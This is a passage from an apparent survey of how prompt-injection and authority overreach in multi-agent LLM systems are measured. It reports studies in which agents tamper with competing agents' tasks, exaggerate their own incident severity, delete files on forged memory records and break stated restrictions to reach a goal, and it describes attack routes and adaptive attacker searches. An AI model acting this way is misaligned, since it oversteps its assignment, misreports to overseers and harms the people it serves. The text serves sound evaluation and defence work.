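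| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulated orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But their figures for the four routes average about 3.2%, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

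The reported effect of signing is harder to accept. Paul and Nandy say it works because injected text can't forge a valid signature, but a signature doesn't expose an injected instruction that a genuine sender passes on. One of the four attacks between agents requires no forgery. It floods the receiver with text until the receiver loses track of its system prompt. This attack succeeded 28% of the time at baseline, and if signing had no effect on it, the average across the four attacks couldn't have fallen below 7%. The provenance record that accompanied each signature may explain some of the reduction, but the study didn't test it separately.

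Scoped tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through tool output succeeded 34% of the time. Paul and Nandy also define an agent as out of scope if it skips a compliance check or passes on a corrupted result, and it can do either without using a forbidden tool.

The layers that look for signs of an attack can only make it succeed less often. The filter included a classifier trained to tell instructions from data, which also flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The researchers refined their attack texts against the agents' system prompts but not against the four defences, so an attacker who adapts to them could succeed more than 4.2% of the time. They tested three older models, including GPT-4o, and reported each attack's highest success rate across the three.

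*Securing the Tool Layer* describes ShieldMCP, a similar mixture that runs outside the agent's model but partly judges what a tool call is meant to do. It cut the success rate of instructions injected into tool output from 47% to under 6%. A check outside the model can therefore still be probabilistic if it has to interpret language.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is attacking them. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied agents whose permissions were wider than their current job. A violation is any action that changes something and that the system permits but the agent was not assigned. The executor at the payments company has a similar gap between permission and assignment when it holds credentials for the whole bank account but an order for only one payment.

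In the main experiment, two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on a shared service. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own jobs, but either could cancel the other's. Kanchi varied whether an agent gained from the other's failure, whether the harmful action appeared in a list of possible actions, and whether the list stated the action's payoff. She ran three models 52 times under each combination.

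No model interfered when the list of actions left out the interfering one, even though the tool for it was still available. When the agents were competing, listing the action led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to interfere in 20 of 52 runs, and stating its payoff raised this to all 52. Stating the payoff also raised the count from 3 runs to 48 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 6 to 18 for GLM-5. The harness writes these lists, so a developer can reduce the problem by leaving out actions that belong to another agent's work. This doesn't always prevent interference. In a smaller test in another setting, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs with the action unlisted.

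Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs. The reasons they gave were mostly that interfering would harm the other agent or be unfair, and they rarely mentioned the limits of their assignment. The runs therefore don't show what these models would do if an action lay outside their assignment but seemed harmless.

Kanchi tested enforcement in a simulated security team, where two agents each had an incident to resolve before a deadline. They shared one escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity. The schedule left enough time for both incidents. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 24. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs.

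A reference monitor that refused any action on another agent's incident necessarily eliminated tampering, because it blocked exactly the actions the study counted as tampering. It also eliminated missed deadlines, which its design did not guarantee. A smaller model acting as judge also stopped all tampering, with at most one missed deadline in 40 runs.

In the run with the missed deadline, an agent got the slot by exaggerating the severity of its *own* incident. Neither defence prevented this kind of misreporting, because each agent had the authority to set its own incident's severity. The environment had only two agents and a clear record of who owned what, so real systems may be harder to police.

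### What the checks leave open

The same weakness would exist in the payments pipeline. A registered supplier could bill for paper it never delivered, at a normal price and to its usual account. The researcher would report the invoice accurately, the reviewer's approval would carry a valid token, and the invoice would pass the policy check. To catch the fraud, the company would have to compare the invoice with a delivery record that neither the supplier nor the agents can write. Kanchi recommends this kind of check on what agents report about their own work.

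An agent can also do harm through a series of permitted steps. If the policy requires extra approval above 5,000 euros, three payments of 4,000 to the same supplier would pass if each were checked separately. Lee and Lee regard this as probably the most important gap in their own design, since planning agents are meant to break goals into steps. They consider a running budget for each session but haven't designed one.

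The experiments concern companies that share trade documents under contracts that forbid showing certain fields to an AI agent. When only a line in the prompt enforced the contract, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases, because a prompt doesn't change the record that a tool returns. When software removed the fields first, they reached the model in none. But protected information outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases. Hiding forbidden tools made little difference, with leaks in 54 of 219 adversarial trials compared with 56 when there was only a prompt.

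A monitor also enforces a policy just as reliably when the policy is wrong. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits to an agreement and to the definitions it relied on. Six of them changed only a field's stated sensitivity. All six changed what the system allowed, but an automatic comparison of the policy's text detected none of them because the text hadn't changed. At the payments company, a rule might let the executor pay verified suppliers. An agent that could mark suppliers as verified could then control which ones the executor may pay without editing the rule.

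Lee and Lee propose that an agent may draft a policy or classification, but only a person may put it into force. The person can still approve a bad draft, especially if an attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. SEAgent carries a similar risk because, when it prompts a user about a blocked action, one option is to allow that pattern permanently.

Strict limits can also make agents less useful, though the evidence is mixed. Uppala tested ordinary requests with the prompt alone and with forbidden tools removed. Removing the tools lowered Qwen's success rate from 60.7% to 48.6% but raised Llama's from 77.9% to 82.1%. The proxy never refused a legitimate call, so Qwen's loss came from how it chose among the remaining tools.

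In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a product their company sells, using a simulated version of its access controls. An agent has to look up a role and load it before it can use that role's tools. In one scenario, a user falsely claimed that a manager had approved deleting some accounts. Agents that could see every tool behaved safely in 58% of 60 runs, and agents limited to a support role did so in all 60. A conventional team of agents did equally well once it had the same role limit, so the limit seems to matter more than the product. But two of the six models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, often failed to complete the steps for loading a role, so they failed ordinary tasks that they could do with a plain list of tools.

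When a rule is too coarse to settle a case, the system can ask a person, but people have limited time. Lee and Lee estimate from simulations that a central team reviewing policy changes would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies. They didn't measure how often those approvers would notice a harmful change.

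## What a measurement of leakage must show

Studies of leakage count very different events as failures, from an attempted upload to a deleted database to a sentence that gets past two hand-offs. The payments company has to decide what "hold" means before it can say that its boundaries hold. Computer security has had a strict definition since 1982.

### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined non-interference for a machine that several users share. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any sequence of commands *w*, delete every command that came from group *G*, and run what remains. Each user *u* in the other group must see the same output either way:

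⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*P*_G(*w*)⟧ᵤ

Here ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ is what *u* sees after the sequence *w*, and *P*_G(*w*) is the same sequence without *G*'s commands. In one example, the commands are those that create, change or delete a certain file. If these commands don't interfere with a user and the file didn't exist at the start, the machine will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist. SRI, the research institute where both authors worked, credits the theory with giving military security policies a formal basis.

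The definition compares two runs, so one log isn't enough to tell whether a system satisfies it. Even if the executor pays the right account, the company doesn't know what the executor would have done with a different invoice.

In the payments pipeline, the outsider's only command is to submit an invoice. Strict non-interference would require the executor to behave identically with and without the invoice, so it could never pay the amount the invoice states. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) raises this objection to strict non-interference for agents in general, because a useful agent has to let untrusted content influence what it does.

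Goguen and Meseguer's scheme already allows for exceptions. A policy can let two groups communicate, but only through a named channel. For the payments company, that channel could be the typed fields for the supplier number and the amount. The exception works less well for a prose report, which carries facts and instructions through the same channel.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore uses the data's content as the criterion. An agent's decision should depend on the task-relevant part of untrusted data and stay the same under manipulation irrelevant to the task. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

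Dongol proves this, under some assumptions about how injections work, for a design that permanently withdraws the tools an injection could use, as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. A company whose agents need those tools after reading untrusted content has to measure how its models behave.

Models can also answer the same input differently on different runs, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a probabilistic form of non-interference for agents written in a language they designed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

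### The effect of adding a directive

Nobody has a model that never obeys untrusted content, but a tester can approximate Dongol's reference agent by giving the real agent nothing to obey. This takes pairs of documents that are identical except for one added directive. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines its attacks in this way, inserting the attacker's instruction while keeping all the original content. Leakage is then the difference between two probabilities:

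*L* = Pr(forbidden action | facts and directive) − Pr(forbidden action | same facts, no directive)

The tester must define the forbidden action precisely enough that every run either contains it or doesn't. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this by specifying a protected condition and which information may pass. The payments company could forbid payments to accounts outside its register but let the amount depend on the invoice.

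The document without the directive should still contain the facts needed to follow that directive. For example, if the directive asks for payment to a new account, the other document should also list the account number, without asking anyone to use it. Otherwise the executor has no way to pay that account, and the comparison exaggerates the directive's effect.

A study should also report both probabilities, because their difference, *L*, is zero for an executor that pays the wrong account half the time whatever the invoice asks for. *L* doesn't measure the effect of false statements either. A false statement that the supplier has changed banks changes the information the executor acts on, and measuring its effect takes a separate comparison between a true document and a false one.

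### Separating authority from readiness to follow requests

A large *L* shows that a directive changed what the agent did, but not that false authority was the reason. Suppose the company tests its executor with three versions of an invoice and gets these invented results:

| Version | What the invoice contains | Forbidden payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No request | The facts, including the other account number | 2% |
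| Plain request | The same facts and a polite request to use that account | 30% |
| Claimed authority | The same request, attributed to the finance director | 34% |

The failure rate was 2% in the first version, 30% with the plain request and 34% with the false claim of authority, so the claim added only four points. A study that ran only the first and last versions would attribute the whole 32-point increase to the claim. Training the model to recognise false claims of authority could at best bring the rate down to about 30%, because the main problem is that the executor tends to follow any request it finds in an invoice.

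Even the four-point difference may be noise. With 100 trials of each version, its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +17 points. The company would need more than 1,000 trials of each version to reduce the margin of error to four points.

A fourth version delivers the same text under another role label, for example as a message from the employee. If the executor made the payment in 30% of those trials too, it would be treating the employee and the invoice alike, and the label would have no effect. If the rate rose to 95%, the label would matter a great deal, though not enough to stop the other 30%. (Position needs its own control, as in WhoWins.)

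This version also shows whether the executor can do the task at all. If it refuses even when an authorised employee asks, its refusal to follow an instruction in an invoice is no evidence about the boundary.

### One set of trials, three failure rates

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows how much the definition of failure can matter. In the version of 20 October 2026, hosted models act as a file-management assistant with a tool that deletes files. The assistant's memory holds a record saying that certain files must be kept and a forged record ordering a clean-up. Leong reached the models through an institution's gateway and couldn't confirm which model answered, so the study refers to "endpoints".

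The main experiment used 50 wordings of the forged record, ten times each, on 29 endpoints, which gave 14,294 valid trials. Leong scored the same trials under three rules:

| What counts as a failure | Average over endpoints | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deletion that names the protected directory | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| A deletion that would cover the protected directory, including one aimed at its parent | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
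| Any deletion | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

The rates differ so much because none of the 50 wordings named a directory. The models had to pick one and usually chose the parent of the protected directory. Under the narrowest rule, this counted as leaving the protected files alone, although deleting the parent directory on a real computer would normally delete those files too. GPT-4o-mini failed in 0.8% of trials under the narrowest rule and in 80% under the middle one.

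The middle rule comes closest to what the owner of the files would care about. But Leong fixed only the narrowest rule before collecting the data and chose the middle one after seeing the results, so the rate under the middle rule is weaker evidence. The deletion tool was simulated and reported success for any directory, so none of the three rates measures actual damage.

### Casual requests and forged authority

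In a separate experiment on ten endpoints, Leong compared the forged record with two others. One was a neutral note that asked for nothing. The other was a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no rank but explained that the directory held only old scratch files. These are five of the ten endpoints:

| Endpoint | Neutral note | Casual request | Forged authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
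| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 150 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 71 | 0 |

All ten endpoints obeyed the casual request in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six obeyed it more often than the forged record. The forged record's claim of authority seems to have made those six less likely to comply. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in more than half of its trials even when nobody had asked it to.

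The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the casual request gave a reason that the forged record didn't, and Leong ran the forged-record trials three days earlier. Nothing in this experiment prohibited deletion, so obeying a colleague wasn't necessarily wrong. The results are still evidence against the idea that deference to rank explains most of these deletions.

Authority did matter in another of Leong's tests, in which the system prompt gave the assistant read-only access and the user asked for a deletion. The assistant attempted the deletion in 53 of 150 trials when a memory record contained a claim that its permissions had been temporarily raised. It never did so when the record contained an equally long justification for the deletion or a prohibition against it, or when there was no record. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 attempts, one in each of its trials, and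 GPT-5.5 made none.

A false claim of authority may therefore matter most when there is a rule it could override. The payments company should test its executor with the approval rule in place, using both plain requests and requests that falsely claim the rule no longer applies.

### Readings that Leong withdrew

The first version of Leong's paper measured how often GPT-4.1-mini detected the forged authority with a keyword search that counted any response containing words such as "fabricated". It reported detection in 98.7% of trials and deletion in 99.3%, which made the model seem to recognise the attack and obey it anyway. When Leong repeated the test and kept the full responses, nearly all the matches came from sentences saying that there was *no* sign of a fabricated claim. The model deleted the files in all 150 trials, and two judge models did not agree on a detection in any of them.

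Leong has withdrawn that reading and says nobody should cite the first version for its headline results. In the new version, Leong no longer gives 1.21% as the only failure rate and claims less for the external monitor. Leong also withdraws statements that vendors had been told of the findings and that the code and data were public. In a further run on ten endpoints, models instructed to check for forgeries still deleted the files 509 times, and they expressed doubt in only 25 of those cases.

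These corrections are unusually frank, and they make the new version more credible than the first. But the new version comes without code or data, and no other researcher has replicated its results.

Leong's evidence from inside the models was also weaker than it looked. In four open-weight models, probes identified the format of a text's source with 97.5 to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was already near its maximum at the first layer, so much of the signal was probably formatting and position. In a stricter test, a probe also perfectly separated two phrasings of the *same* source. That result triggered a stopping rule Leong had set in advance, so the analysis ended without a verdict on whether the models represent authority.

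### Failures at each hand-off and at the end

In a pipeline, the same attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Suppose an instruction in an invoice survives in 40% of the researcher's reports, the supervisor turns half of those into orders, and the gate in front of the bank lets through one such order in ten. The rate of forbidden payments is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 2%

Each factor after the first is the failure rate among the cases that reached that stage, so the formula doesn't assume that the stages are independent. If the company measured only payments, it would see the 2% but miss that a fifth of hostile invoices produce an order to pay, and that losses would therefore rise tenfold if the gate broke. Safin and colleagues reported a judgment bypass rate beside their unsafe action rate for the same reason.

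Reporting only one of the later factors creates the opposite problem, as with the 97.3% success rate after escalation in He et al. A study should therefore state how many attempts each percentage is based on.

A measurement of leakage must also count attempted and completed actions separately. In one of Leong's tests, three models attempted a forbidden deletion in at least 99.4% of trials, but a gate outside the model blocked every attempt. A company that attributed the lack of completed deletions to cautious models might think it could safely remove the gate.

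Leong's full sandbox test shows how a monitor can work correctly and still let an attacker succeed. Across 1,350 trials, the monitor rejected all 750 records with a missing, forged or expired credential before they reached any model. It also blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the directory covered by a signed token. Leong confirmed the result by comparing the files before and after each trial rather than relying on the monitor's messages.

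But some validly signed records contained an attacker's request to delete something *inside* the permitted directory, and the assistant complied in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor had no rule against it. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and counting only deletions outside the permitted directory would have missed it.

### Labels as the model received them

The record should contain the final input to the model, including every role label, the tool definitions and the order of the messages. A log of the intended input isn't enough, because software may relabel text between the harness and the model. Leong didn't test whether the gateway passed on system prompts and tool definitions unchanged. If it altered them, some of the failures could be due to the gateway rather than the models.

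The order and roles of messages can change the result a lot. Leong ran the same 50 attacks in two layouts, one ending with a tool result and the other with a user message. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 28.8% of trials with the first layout and 5.2% with the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed in 19.2% and 54.8%. The layouts also differed in other ways, so the last message may not fully explain these changes. A company should test the layout its own harness produces.

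The log should also record the date and any identifier the provider returns for its system version. GPT-4.1 failed in 16 of 74 trials on one system version and in 1 of 126 on another, under the same model name and test conditions.

### Scoring fixed in advance

Researchers who choose a scoring rule after seeing the results can end up with the one that gives the most striking number, even without meaning to. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents this but doesn't ensure that the rule is good, as Leong's narrowest rule shows. A small pilot would probably have revealed that models were deleting the parent directory, and Leong could then have corrected the rule before collecting the main data.

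The rule must also cover trials that break down. In another of Leong's experiments, all 500 GPT-5.5 trials ended in a technical error because the endpoint rejected one of the settings. Leong's software recorded them as trials in which the model hadn't deleted anything, which made a model that never answered look perfectly safe. When Leong repeated the trials with a working setting, GPT-5.5 made no deletions, but only these later trials are evidence of that.

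### What zero failures can establish

Suppose the executor resists 300 hostile invoices out of 300. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of trials. A 1% failure rate may sound low, but an attacker can send more than one invoice. With a failure rate *p* and *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For Leong's lowest rate and 100 attempts, this gives

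1 − (1 − 0.0121)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

At a 12.9% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in five attempts. To show that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any success, the company needs about 5,800 independent trials without a successful attack.

These formulas fail when the trials aren't independent, which is common in this kind of research. A tester might get 300 trials by running ten wordings 30 times each. If a given wording either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the test amounts to ten trials with an upper bound of 26%. More generally, if each wording has *m* repeats and their results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials are worth only about

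*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Leong gives an extreme case from a different experiment, which removed the untrusted content before the models saw it. None of 10,245 responses contained a forbidden deletion. Treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.03%. But they came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, and counting those instead gives 4%. Even this is too optimistic, because the 74 combinations weren't independent of one another either.

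A study that draws conclusions about models in general should also report an interval that accounts for differences between models. When Leong treated all 14,294 trials as independent, the interval around the lowest failure rate ran from 0.99% to 1.34%. Trials on the same model tend to agree, and resampling whole models to account for this widened the interval to 0.5–2.1%. Leong chose the 29 endpoints because they were available, so even the wider interval is weak evidence about other models.

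The 70% figure has the same problem. Under the narrowest rule, 16 of the 29 endpoints never failed, while the worst failed in 8% of trials. Applying the formula to each endpoint separately and then averaging the results gives about a 30% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The average failure rate therefore overstates the risk for most of these endpoints and badly understates it for a few. The payments company needs figures for the particular models it runs.

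Attackers don't make independent attempts either, because they can drop a wording that fails and reuse one that works.

### Attackers with a stated budget

A test also needs an attacker that can learn from failures. Leong had a language model repeatedly rewrite an attack against the strongest single prompt defence found for GPT-4.1-mini. Within 50 queries, the model produced a wording that worked every time. In another run, a different attacking model needed 62 queries to find a wording that succeeded in three of five trials. That wording then succeeded on all 120 tasks that the search hadn't used.

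Testing the most successful wording on new tasks matters because an attacker who tries many wordings will find some that succeed by luck. In this case, the small first sample understated the danger.

A similar search against Claude Sonnet 5 found nothing in 900 queries. But the attacking model, GPT-4.1-mini, was much weaker and didn't know the text of the defence, so a human expert or a stronger model might have done better. A claim that a defence survived an adaptive attack therefore means little without the number of attempts, who or what the attacker was, and what the attacker could see. For the payments company, the number of attempts should reflect how many invoices a fraudster could send before an employee noticed.

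### Legitimate tasks completed

An agent that does nothing will pass every test of leakage, so a study of leakage must also measure how much permitted work the agent does. In one of Leong's two message layouts, Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted every attack but also carried out none of 50 authorised deletions, so the result doesn't show whether it can tell an authorised request from a forged one.

A low completion rate can result from the test harness rather than from the model's caution or the monitor. In the sandbox test, Claude Sonnet 5 completed only 25 of 50 legitimate deletions because the harness limited each reply to 500 tokens, which often cut off the tool call. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model completed 49 of 50. The higher limit also raised the number of deletions the attacker obtained inside the permitted directory from 31 to 36 of 42, so the short limit had made the system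 look both less useful and safer than it was.

### Tasks in which success proves a violation

Many of these scoring problems disappear if the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 such tasks for agents that test the security of websites. In one of them, the agent has an ordinary user's account at a help desk and has to find a secret code in a ticket that the user can't open. The only way to get the code is to reassign the ticket, which the instructions forbid, so an agent that submits the correct code must have broken the rule.

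Caldwell and colleagues also ran every task without the restriction to see whether each model could find the code. With the restriction, the agent submitted the code in 227 of 1,440 runs across eight models. Each of these is a proven violation, provided the task's designers didn't overlook a permitted route to the code.

A missing code doesn't show that the agent obeyed the rule, because it may have broken the rule and still failed. Caldwell and colleagues used a judge model to check the logs of the runs without a submitted code, and it flagged 331 more violations. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code by a forbidden route but never submitted it. An expert then checked 100 of the runs without a submitted code, half of which the judge had flagged. The expert found 36 violations, all among the 50 flagged runs, so the other 14 flags were wrong. The true total is therefore at least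 227 and probably somewhat below the combined 558.

| Model | Found the code without the restriction | Proven violations | Stayed within the restriction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% (57–82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% (22–48%) |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% (79–93%) |

The last column combines the proven violations with those the judge identified, and its intervals account for repeated runs of the same task. Trinity had the best score of the eight models, but it could rarely complete the task even when everything was permitted, so its low rate of proven violations may reflect a lack of skill more than compliance with the rule. Opus was more capable than Sonnet and much more likely to stay within the restriction, so a model's ability to break a rule doesn't by itself determine how often it will.

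None of the tasks has an honest solution, which puts unusual pressure on the agents, so violations would probably be rarer in ordinary work. The tasks also cover only websites and involve no attacker. The agents may have recognised the format from security contests, which could have made them either more or less careful.

The payments company could build a similar test by setting the reviewer to reject every payment and connecting the executor to a dummy bank. Any payment that reached the bank would prove, without anyone having to interpret the executor's reasoning, that it had paid without approval. The company should also run the test with genuine approvals to make sure the executor can pay at all. If no payment arrived after a rejection, someone would still have to read the log to see whether the supervisor had ordered one.
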